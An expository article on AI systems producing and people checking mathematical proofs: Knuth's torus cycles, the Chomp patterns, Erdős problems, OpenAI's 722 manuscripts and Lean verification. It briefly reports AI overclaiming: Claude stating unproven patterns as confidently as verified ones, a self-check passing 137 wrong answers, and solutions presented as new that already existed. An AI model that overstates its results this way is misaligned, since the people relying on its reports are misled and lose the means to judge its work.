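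Van den Essen asked whether someone could have found the example without AI. The third output of Alpöge's map is a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and no invertible polynomial map has an output that factors like this. So he chose the similar product x + x²y + x³z as one output, made the other two as simple as possible, and solved for the unknown coefficients, taking the simplest option whenever he had a choice. The problem reduced to polynomials in one variable, and he arrived at essentially the same map with elementary algebra. This is good evidence that people could have found the example, but weaker evidence that anyone would have, since he took the decisive hint, a third output that factors, from the known example.

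The conjecture had already been disproved on 19 July, but the later explanation showed mathematicians where to look for other examples. It also gave them a reason to believe that the two-dimensional case might behave differently from the others, since the known constructions need at least three dimensions.

### Knuth's loops

The second candidate was a rule that had to work for infinitely many grids. Each grid has m³ points labeled ijk, where each coordinate runs from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arcs leave every point, each adding 1 to a different coordinate. Adding 1 to m − 1 gives 0, so the grid wraps around in every direction, forming a torus. The task is to divide the 3m³ arcs among three Hamiltonian cycles, which are loops that visit every point exactly once before returning to their start.

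In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) says he had solved the problem for m = 3 and wanted a general method. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Each solution is a certificate, since anyone can check it by following the three loops, but together they cover no m above 16. In late February 2026, Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to write down what it had learned after every experiment.

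Claude went through 31 of these "explorations" in about an hour. It first restated the task as choosing one permutation of the three directions at each point. It then tried simple formulas for the choice, which failed, and a brute-force search for m = 3, which was too slow. Several attempts used a snake-like path that sweeps through the grid row by row. One such path is a good loop, but the remaining arcs were hard to divide into two more loops.

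The 15th exploration introduced an idea that later explorations kept using. Let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arc raises s by 1, so the points form m layers and each loop passes through them in order. With this framework, a search found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second, and simulated annealing, a kind of random search, found one for m = 4. More searching produced more solutions but no pattern, and after the 25th exploration Claude noted that it needed "pure math."

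The 27th exploration came close. For every m from 3 to 9, it gave three loops that each visited every point, but some of them used the same arcs at 3(m − 1) of the points. Two explorations later, Claude ruled out that whole approach. In the 30th, it went back to the solution that simulated annealing had found ten explorations earlier and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In the 31st, it turned this observation into a short program, which worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

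During the session, Stappers had to restart Claude after errors, lost some results in the process, and repeatedly reminded it to keep its notes.

The rule says which coordinate to raise by 1 at each point:

| Position | First loop | Second loop | Third loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 and j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0, any other j | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 and i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1, any other i | j | i | k |
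| s = m − 1 and i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1, any other i | j | k | i |

For m = 3, start the first loop at 022. The coordinates add up to 4, so s is 1. Since i is not 2, the fourth row applies and j goes up from 2 to 0, giving 002. Now s is 2 and i is 0, so k goes up from 2 to 0, giving 000. There s is 0 and j is not 2, so k goes up again. The loop continues like this:

022 → 002 → 000 → 001 → 011 → 012 → 010 → 020 → 021 → 121

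It visits all nine points that begin with 0 before moving to one that begins with 1. After 27 steps it returns to 022.

### Why more tests would not have finished the job

Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and the rule worked on all 50 grids, the largest of which has more than a million points. He concluded that the problem was solved for odd m. Knuth called this a reasonable conclusion but wrote that "a rigorous proof was still needed".

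Testing the grid for m = 101 is a complete check of that case, as conclusive as the calculation for the Jacobian counterexample, but it proves nothing about m = 103. However many cases someone tests, infinitely many odd numbers remain, and a pattern that has held so far can still fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41².

Knuth's note contains a closer example. For m = 3 there are 11,502 possible loops through all the points, and he defined a natural way to extend any of them to larger odd grids. Most fail for m = 5, where one of them gives a loop of 75 points instead of 125. The extension works for 1,012 loops at m = 5, but 16 of those fail for m = 7. Anyone who tested only 3 and 5 would have wrongly accepted those 16. The other 996 work for every odd m.

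So for this family, tests at 5 and 7 are enough, and the 47 larger grids that Stappers tested added nothing. But we need a proof to know that. Without one, nobody could tell whether the first failure would come at 7, at 103 or never.

Knuth used this to count the alternatives. He found that 760 of the 4,554 ways to divide the arcs for m = 3 extend to all odd m by rules of the same kind as Claude's. Claude's was one of them, and he found none he considered nicer. A correspondent known as Exocija then found a rule that depends only on s and j, which is number 369 on Knuth's list. Exocija found the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

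### Knuth's proof

It is easy to see that, for every m, the three paths never share an arc and together use every arc, because each row of the rule contains i, j and k exactly once. A proof is still needed that each path visits all m³ points before it closes. Claude did not provide this proof, and Knuth wrote it. His proof for the first path goes as follows.

1. The first coordinate, i, changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. Until the path reaches such a point, it stays among the m² points that share the same i. So it is enough to show that it visits all of them before it leaves.
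2. Every step raises s by 1, so the path is back in the layer s = 0 after every m steps. Call these m steps a round. Since a round contains one point from each layer, the path needs m rounds with no repeats.
3. When i = 0, the path enters at 0(m−1)2. In each round, k goes up by 2 and j goes down by 2, wrapping around where necessary. Because m is odd, adding 2 over and over takes k through all m values before any of them comes back. The exit point, 0(m−1)1, is the last one it reaches.
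4. When i is between 0 and m − 1, each round lowers j by 1 and raises k by 1. The path enters with j = m − 1 and gets back to that value in the layer s = 0 only after m rounds.
5. When i = m − 1, each round raises j by 1 and lowers k by 1. Again the path leaves after m rounds, and its next point is 0(m−1)2, where it started.

In the trace for m = 3, the three rounds with i = 0 end at 000, 012 and 021. The last digits are 0, 2 and 1, each 2 more than the one before it modulo 3.

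Of these steps, only the third needs m to be odd. If m is 4, adding 2 takes k through only two values, and the path leaves after visiting eight of the 16 points. The proof shows why the rule works and where it will stop working, which a table of successful tests for odd m could not do.

The other two loops need similar arguments, which Knuth put in an appendix. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had formalized the proof by 4 March, within a week of the note's first version. Knuth was glad to hear it, "because I've been getting more errorprone lately".

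### Even grids

Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that the case m = 2 is impossible. Claude got stuck on larger even grids. Stappers let it work for about four more hours, and it spent much of that time making its searches faster, although it needed a general construction.

On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, reported a rule for even m of 8 or more, in code that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had written. He had tested it on every even m from 8 to 200 and on some larger values up to 2,000, where the grid has 8 billion points. The rule was far more complicated than the one for odd m, and he thought a proof by hand would be much messier.

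Two days later he asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the rule always works. The result was the 14-page *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which Ho said he had not edited. It uses the same layers as before. In all but the last two, the first loop always raises i, the second j and the third k. With only those layers, each path would break up into m separate loops. The last two layers contain exceptions that join these loops.

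To show that the joining works, the proof considers only the points where a path returns to the layer s = 0. If these visits form a single loop through the layer's m² points, then the full path is a single loop through all m³ points. The proof then applies the same method to a single row of that layer, showing that the path visits the row's points in one loop and that the detours between these visits cover each remaining point exactly once.

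The method is easy to follow, but the details are not. The rule for one of the two special layers alone takes a table of 39 lines, some of which depend on whether 4 divides m. In several steps of the proof, the reader has to substitute this table and go through the cases. Knuth called the paper "apparently flawless", which is more cautious than saying that someone had checked every case, and his note does not name anyone who did.

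The result does not depend on that paper alone. Keston Aquino-Michaels, who also worked with GPT and Claude, found a considerably simpler construction for even m. In *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, Park (2026) gives a separate proof for every m from 3 upwards. Ho's rule leaves out two even grids, m = 4 and m = 6, but these need no general argument because Stappers had already found explicit solutions for them.

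### An earlier division of the work

Before AI systems could propose complete rules, some mathematicians used them to look for places where a rule might exist. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, with mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney, described this approach in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. They trained a neural network to predict one mathematical quantity from others. If it predicted better than chance, the quantities were probably related. They then measured which inputs affected the prediction most, and the mathematicians tried to work out the relationship.

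In knot theory, the researchers looked for a link between a knot's signature, a whole number that can be calculated from a drawing of the knot, and geometric quantities such as the volume of the space around it. The network predicted the signature well, and three of the geometric quantities contributed most to its predictions. Marc Lackenby and András Juhász combined these three into a new number, which they called the natural slope. They conjectured that the slope differs from twice the signature by no more than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant.

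Several large collections of knots supported the conjecture, and it was false. The team built counterexamples from braids of a special form, which their collections had not contained. They repaired the statement by bringing in another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space becomes at its tightest point. Then they proved that

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ C × volume / (injectivity radius)³

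for some constant C that is the same for all the knots in question. When the radius is very small, the right-hand side is large, which leaves room for the knots that broke the first version.

The second project concerned a question about permutations that had been open for about 40 years. Certain pairs of permutations give rise to a graph, which is a network of points and links, and a polynomial that is important in representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. The question is whether the graph alone determines the polynomial. A neural network could predict the polynomial fairly well from the graph, which suggested that the answer was yes. Some links mattered much more than others to the prediction. Guided by those links, Geordie Williamson found a way to split each graph into a cube-like part and a remainder, and proved a formula that recovers the polynomial from one particular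 split. The team conjectured that any split of this kind would work, which would answer the question for these permutations. They tested the conjecture on about three million examples but did not prove it.

The neural networks in this work indicated that a relation existed and which quantities it involved, but people had to supply the conjecture and the proof. In Knuth's problem, Claude supplied an exact rule, and for even grids AI systems supplied the rule and a proof. A pattern in the data was still only a reason to look for a proof, and the failed conjecture about knots shows that even a large sample can miss counterexamples.

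### Proved, machine-verified and supported

Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, built this distinction into the way he reported his results. He is at Purdue University, and by his own account his mathematical training consisted of one course in multivariable calculus. In the summer of 2026 he worked with Claude on problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Claude produced the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and decided what evidence each claim needed. He sorted the claims under three labels:

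- "Proved" means that the paper gives a complete mathematical argument.
- "Machine-verified" means that a computer has confirmed an identity, either symbolically or by exact arithmetic over a stated range.
- "Supported" means that a pattern fits the data in a stated range but has no proof.

The middle label, "machine-verified", covers two kinds of check. A symbolic calculation can establish a formula for all values at once, as it does for the determinant of Alpöge's map, while exact arithmetic establishes only the cases it is run on. Under Padhi's definitions, Claude's rule for odd grids was machine-verified up to m = 101 and only supported for larger m until Knuth proved it.

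One of the five problems also shows that a finite claim can be hard to check. In the game of Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular bar of chocolate and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. Zeilberger and a co-author had asked for a bar with at least three winning first moves, and Padhi and Claude found one with 10 rows and 42 columns.

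The three moves are easy to write down, but the list alone doesn't prove that they win. A move wins only if every reply to it loses, and checking that depends on the positions that follow. The program worked through about 29 billion positions in under half an hour, so Padhi checked its result by having it solve the game again in a smaller box and by running a separately written program, which gave the same result. Two programs that differ in design can still share a mistake, but this is much less likely than a mistake in one. He also tested the programs on bars whose winning moves were already known.

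The same study contains the pattern that failed. Consider positions with some full rows at the top, each b squares long, and below them a column of single squares. For any given top part, there is at most one number of single squares that makes the position a loss for the player who moves next. Exact computation gave these numbers:

| Full rows | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 | b = 6 | b = 7 | Apparent formula |
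|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | b − 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | numbers not divisible by 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 2b − 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 3b − 5 |

For three full rows, the formula 2b − 3 is correct in five consecutive cases, then gives 11 when the answer is 12. For four rows, 3b − 5 is also correct in five cases, then gives 16 when the answer is 14.

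The first formula, b − 1, looks no more convincing in the table than the others, but it has a proof. With one full row, the position is an L with the poisoned square at the corner. If the two arms are equally long, every move shortens one of them, and the opponent can shorten the other to match. Eventually the first player has only the poisoned square left. This works for arms of any length, so the formula holds however large b is. The formula for two full rows fits all six values but has no proof, and after the other two failures Padhi was not willing to treat it as more than a coincidence.

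An attempt to prove 2b − 3 would have run into the problem, because the proof needs certain nearby positions to be wins for the player who moves next, and at b = 7 one of them is a loss. From three rows of seven with 11 single squares below, a player can leave the opponent in that losing position by biting off just the last square of the third row. The formula had worked for smaller bars because none of the corresponding positions was a loss.

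A run of successes is stronger evidence when larger cases cannot bring in anything new. Claude's rule for odd grids treats a point according only to whether s, i and j take a few special values, and a bigger grid has no new kinds of point, so 50 successes were strong evidence even before the proof. In Chomp, a longer bar allows positions that no shorter bar contains, so five successes meant little, although the numbers alone did not show this.

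Padhi found that Claude reported patterns that fitted five values as confidently as identities that a computer had verified symbolically. He had to insist that it label the two separately.

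## People checking long written proofs by AI

Padhi used the label "proved" for claims with a complete mathematical argument, but someone still has to read the argument and decide whether it is right. Knuth's proof for the first loop takes five short steps. AI systems now also write proofs of 50 or 90 pages in specialised fields, which no short calculation can confirm. Unless somebody has produced a formal proof, the main check on such a paper is an expert reading it.

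### What an expert looks for

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to work on open problems about Banach spaces, which are spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length. Checking the answers meant reading each proof, making sure that the theorems it cited applied, comparing the result with the original question, and rewriting the argument clearly. The rewriting is part of the check because people usually notice gaps when writing out an argument that they might skim over when reading it.

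Experts check a long proof by comparing the theorem with the question, looking for the step where the new idea comes in, and trying that step on a case they already understand. They rarely start at the first line and work down. Many wrong proofs fail these checks. The errors in those that pass tend to take up little space in the text.

An error as small as a wrong sign can invalidate a proof. The expression x² − 2x + 3 equals (x − 1)² + 2, so it is positive for every x. If the +3 is miswritten as −3, it equals (x − 1)² − 4, which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 3. A proof that needs the expression to be positive looks much the same with either sign, and the step that fails may come fifty pages after the error.

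A proof can also contain an unstated change in its assumptions. One of the Banach space problems starts from Kottman's theorem that every infinite-dimensional space contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 whose distances from one another are all greater than 1. Elton and Odell improved this to distances of at least 1 + ε, for some fixed positive number ε. Distances of 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4 and so on meet the first condition but not the second, because they get arbitrarily close to 1. For a related kind of distance in complex spaces, mathematicians knew that the first result always holds, and the open problem was whether the second does too. A proof that switched from "more than 1" to "more than 1 by a fixed amount" without justification would have assumed what it was meant to prove.

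Misquoted theorems are also hard to spot, because the error can't be seen in the proof itself. Another of the problems grew out of work by Pełczyński, who showed that if a weakly compact operator has a certain property, its adjoint has a matching one. He gave an example where this fails without weak compactness. If a proof cites the theorem without that condition, a reader who half remembers the theorem will miss the mistake unless she looks up the original.

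Sometimes every line of an AI proof is correct but the result is already known, as with an Erdős problem that had appeared in a 2012 olympiad selection test. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, objected that the model had only found existing solutions, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts.

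### The unit distance proof

Seven months later, OpenAI had a result on an Erdős problem that did hold up. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős noticed that a longer distance gives more pairs. Most points in a large grid have 12 others at distance 5, with four along the rows and columns and eight that are 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into unit distances, which gives about 6n pairs. In larger grids, some distances give even more pairs per point.

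This makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed δ greater than 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding, for some fixed δ greater than 0, arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

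Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. To get more pairs, he kept this number system and used more and more primes, because a product of suitable primes is a sum of two squares in many ways. The model instead fixed the primes and used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. The extra factors produce many numbers of length 1, and each links a large share of the points in pairs. Known theorems show that such a sequence exists and that other quantities in the calculation don't grow fast enough to spoil the result.

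*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. They found the AI's proof valid but "unnecessarily subtle", and wrote a shorter one. The original needed a suitably large number of primes, but Will Sawin saw after reading it that one is enough. The paper's worked example uses the prime 101 and gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive δ, however small, contradicts the conjecture, and Sawin has since raised the value to 0.014. Because these mathematicians built a proof themselves, the evidence for the theorem is stronger than if they had only endorsed the original.

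Not all nine did the same job. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the algebraic number theory in it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Tim Gowers writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, so he discusses what the result implies about AI. Litt, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had known little or nothing about the problem, but this did not hinder them because the proof came from their field, even though the question did not. Whoever organises a check therefore has to work out first what the proof is about, because the obvious experts on the question may be the wrong people to ask.

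The check also went well because the proof was short. Victor Wang notes that the complete argument takes only a few pages for a reader who knows graduate-level number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer.

Wood also notes that the AI's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work, although the model was in some sense familiar with it. She adds that a celebrated success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she believes mathematicians are not ready for this.

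### How a careful reader can accept mostly wrong proofs

The number of wrong proofs an AI system produces matters even to someone who reads only one proof at a time. Suppose the system produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 20 are correct, and a reader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. She accepts 19 of the 20 correct proofs and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 68 proofs she accepts, or 28%, are correct, although she judged 95% of the 1,000 correctly.

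If 500 of the 1,000 had been correct, the same reader would have accepted 475 correct proofs and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the proofs she accepted would have been correct. An expert's acceptance of a proof therefore means little unless we know roughly what share of the proofs she was given were correct.

A second reader makes an accepted proof much more likely to be correct. Before anyone reads a proof, the odds that it is correct are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A reader is 19 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by 19. The odds are 19 to 49 (28%) after one acceptance and 361 to 49 (88%) after two. The second reader needs to check only the 68 proofs that the first accepted.

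This calculation assumes that the second reader's mistakes are independent of the first's. If 20 of the 49 wrong proofs rely on the same false version of a theorem, one that everyone in the field misremembers, the second reader will accept all 20, plus 5% of the other 29.

| Readers | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19.0 | 49.0 | 28% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 18.1 | 2.5 | 88% |
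| Two, with 20 shared mistakes | 18.1 | 21.5 | 46% |
| Three, with 20 shared mistakes | 17.1 | 20.1 | 46% |

The third reader adds almost nothing and causes one more correct proof to be rejected. Someone who looked up the cited theorem would remove all 20. When checkers are likely to miss the same errors, as colleagues with the same training or two copies of the same language model might, a different kind of check is more useful than another reading.

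### Screening 700 Erdős problems

Counts of how AI proofs fare when people check them are rare, but Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They took 700 problems that Bloom's database listed as open and gave them to Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and then checks them. People graded the proofs that passed Aletheia's check.

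| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the system's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The system's own check had accepted all 137 fundamentally wrong answers. Of the graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct, which is close to the 28% in the invented example.

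The next stage removed an even larger share, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers, because the system had read the question in a way that Erdős did not intend. These readings usually made the problem trivial. A referee who checked only whether each proof was valid would have passed all 50. For eight of the remaining 13 problems, the literature already contained a solution. Most of the value of the human review therefore came from people who understood the intent of each question and knew the existing work.

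The study dates from January 2026, and stronger models would surely do better on the first count. It is less clear how much they would improve on the other two, because some of the misreadings came from loosely worded problems and a forgotten paper can be hard for anyone to find.

### First Proof

In the First Proof experiment, mathematicians set questions from their own research. They have already solved these questions but have not put the answers online. The graders therefore have a proof they trust, although an AI system may prove the same theorem in a completely different way. In early 2026, the organisers released the first batch of ten questions and held back the answers for a short time.

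OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. Before posting, its researchers had passed the proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the score at "at least five", with several others still under review. The company had at first believed that its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still could not give an exact score after most of a week, even though there were only ten proofs, they had received a great deal of attention, and the answer to each question was known.

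Feng and colleagues entered Aletheia too, and reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that it solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of the experts they asked. The experts disagreed on the eighth problem. Competent readers can differ over whether a missing step is routine or a real gap.

The first batch was informal in other ways. People at OpenAI sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand steps after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes the second batch, which the organisers ran as a formal benchmark. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic groups got one attempt at each of ten new questions, with no further contact. The organisers then published the human and AI solutions, the costs, the logs and the evaluations, including referee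 reports. The published reports let outsiders check the grades as well as the proofs.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, follows a similar rule for its collection of unsolved problems. When a program accepts an answer, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page, but it adds the answer to the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

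### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, far more proofs than any such procedure could handle. The problems were among about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Papers from one model can build on each other like this, so three manuscripts that agree may be only one piece of evidence.

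OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists the changes: repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies between papers, and one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. However, a human author would usually have made some of them before anyone else saw the paper.

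The three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts (0.4%) reflect only the fatal errors that somebody found and reported within a day, so this figure is not an error rate. Nobody knows how many of the manuscripts an expert had read by then. At one week per manuscript, one person would need almost 14 years to read them all carefully. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time, so all 372 results took less than seven weeks of it.

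OpenAI warned in its notes on the manuscripts that results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the amount of verification varied, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes the Lean files attached to many of the results and the procedure for revisions, but mentions no review of the papers by people. That left the reading to outside mathematicians. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed mathematicians' scrutiny and would withdraw whatever it could not repair. A campaign group of professional mathematicians replied that they had never asked for this work.

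More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean files, including the three that OpenAI withdrew. For the rest, people had often not yet run the basic tests that would show what the files proved, as Kevin Buzzard wrote five weeks later in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). So by mid-November, belief that most of the collection was correct still rested on the model's record and the absence of reported errors. That absence is weak evidence for a paper that few people have opened, but much better evidence for the solutions to the handful of famous problems in the set, which specialists had good reason to examine at once.

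### AI systems as proof readers

If people cannot read everything, AI systems might do some of the reading. One example involves a proof written without AI. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had not planned to release it for another year. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models. Torres (2026) collected these announcements in a newsletter, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

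At ten minutes a page, which is fast for research mathematics, one person would need four working weeks to read 940 pages. The AI models were therefore much faster than any human reader could have been, but the episode doesn't establish that they were more accurate. It is unclear from Vakil's note how serious the problems were, whether Conrad had already noticed some of them, and how many false alarms people discarded before writing to him. Alpöge's formal proof of the same hypothesis came out that day, but knowing the theorem was true didn't help anyone judge the draft, because a proof of a true theorem can still be wrong.

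Aletheia's own check, on the other hand, let through 137 wrong answers to Erdős's problems. Part of the difference may be that models improved between January and November, but the two tasks also differ. When a reader reports an error, someone else can check the line in question. A verdict of "no errors found" points to no particular line, so its value depends entirely on how reliable the reader is.

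This suggests using AI readers to reject proofs and being more cautious about letting them approve proofs. In the earlier example, one human reader accepted 19 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones. Suppose an AI reader then finds a real fault in 44 of the 49 wrong proofs, but also reports some imaginary faults in the correct ones, and a person checks each reported fault. The person rejects the 44 and keeps all the correct proofs, provided they recognise the false alarms. That leaves 19 correct proofs and five wrong ones, so 79% are correct, and the person has read only the disputed passages.

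The saving shrinks if the AI reader raises too many false alarms, since an expert has to spend time on each one. It also shrinks if the AI reader resembles the AI author, because a model that recalls a theorem incorrectly when it writes a proof may make the same error when it checks one. This is the case of shared mistakes in the table. The risk was unusually low for the reports on Masullo's draft, which came from several different models, none of which had written it.

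### Stating what someone has checked

Some authors now state what they have checked, because readers cannot assume that an author has gone through every line of a proof. Tianle Liu (2026) gives a detailed example in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*. Each step of the walk picks two of the n coordinates at random and rotates an n-dimensional object in their plane by a random angle. The paper is about how many steps it takes for the object's orientation to become almost completely random.

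At least n(n − 1)/2 steps are needed, because it takes that many independent numbers to describe an orientation. In ten dimensions, that means at least 45 steps. Earlier in 2026, other mathematicians had shown that some constant multiple of n² log n steps is enough. Liu's paper removes the logarithm, so the upper and lower bounds both grow like n².

Liu, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, developed the proof with OpenAI's Codex in about three days and spent roughly one more on repairs and checks. The result runs to more than 85 pages. The paper sets out who or what has checked each part:

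- Liu has reviewed the theorem, the cited sources, the overall structure, the main reductions and the way the parts depend on each other.
- AI agents searched for counterexamples to intermediate claims, which led Liu to drop several that were false. Programs repeated some of the finite algebra exactly, and a collaborator had Claude Opus 5 go through the paper twice.
- Nobody has yet finished a line-by-line check of several long technical derivations.

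Liu therefore calls the paper a "preliminary proof report" and promises to record further checks in later versions. He treats agreement between AI systems only as a reason to look further. The unchecked derivations are long local calculations, where a wrong sign would be hardest to see. Identifying them is more useful than a general assurance that the author has verified the proof, because it shows a second reader where to begin.

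In the Banach space study, the Acuavivas completed a human check of the five main proofs, the longest of which is about 50 pages. They corrected minor mistakes and posted the original AI outputs on a website for comparison with the published versions. They state that none of the proofs is formal, and they take responsibility for the mathematics. They keep these five proofs separate from the answers of a pipeline that selected problems automatically from the literature, and they do not present those answers as finished papers.

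The researchers were limited more by checking proofs than by finding them. They write that they worked on Banach spaces because whoever checks a proof has to understand the definitions, the cited results and the surrounding literature. The same pipeline could have collected open problems from almost any field, but they could not have vouched for the answers.

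## What a computer check of a proof settles

The Acuavivas could vouch only for proofs in a field they knew well. A formal proof removes that limit, because Lean's kernel checks a theorem about Banach spaces the same way it checks one about prime numbers. But people still have to set up the check properly and know what a pass means.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. In programming, 7 is a term of the type "whole number", and a program that expects a whole number rejects a word. Similarly, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is a term of the type "2 + 2 = 4". Proving a theorem means writing a term of its type, and checking the proof means confirming that the term has that type.

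Here are two complete theorems in Lean:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl

theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In the first, the statement stands between the colon and `:=`, and the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that anything equals itself. So the kernel has to find out whether 2 + 2 and 4 are the same thing. Write S(n) for the number after n. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + S(m) is S(n + m). These give

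2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4,

and the kernel accepts the proof. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the two sides come out different and the kernel rejects it.

The second theorem states that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. Lean stores h, a proof of "A and B", as a pair in which h.1 proves A and h.2 proves B. The theorem's proof puts these two parts in the opposite order. If it mistakenly used ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would reject it because that pair has the type "A and B", not "B and A".

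The proof of `swap` is a function that turns a proof of one statement into a proof of another. A proof that something holds for every whole number n is also a function, which takes n and returns a proof for that n. The kernel goes through the function's definition once and confirms that the output has the right type whatever n is, without trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. A finite check can therefore settle a claim about infinitely many cases, which Stappers could not do by testing 50 grids.

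Lean also has a type called False, which should have no terms. To disprove a statement, someone writes a function that would turn any proof of it into a term of False. If the kernel accepted an actual term of False, every statement, true or false, would have a proof.

People and AI systems mostly write short commands such as "simplify" rather than full terms. A part of Lean called the elaborator turns these commands into terms, which can be enormous. Since the kernel checks the finished term, users need to trust only the kernel and understand only the statement, no matter how the proof was found.

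### Axioms and placeholders

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without a proof. Almost all mathematics in Lean uses at most three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone sorts objects into classes, related objects land in the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick a term from any type that has one.

A file can also add axioms of its own:

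```
axiom cheat : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := cheat
```

The kernel correctly accepts this theorem because it follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms five` reveals this dependence by listing `cheat`.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets people work on the rest of an argument first, and Lean warns them that the theorem is unfinished. A theorem that depends on a `sorry` has `sorryAx` in its axiom list, even if the gap is many files away.

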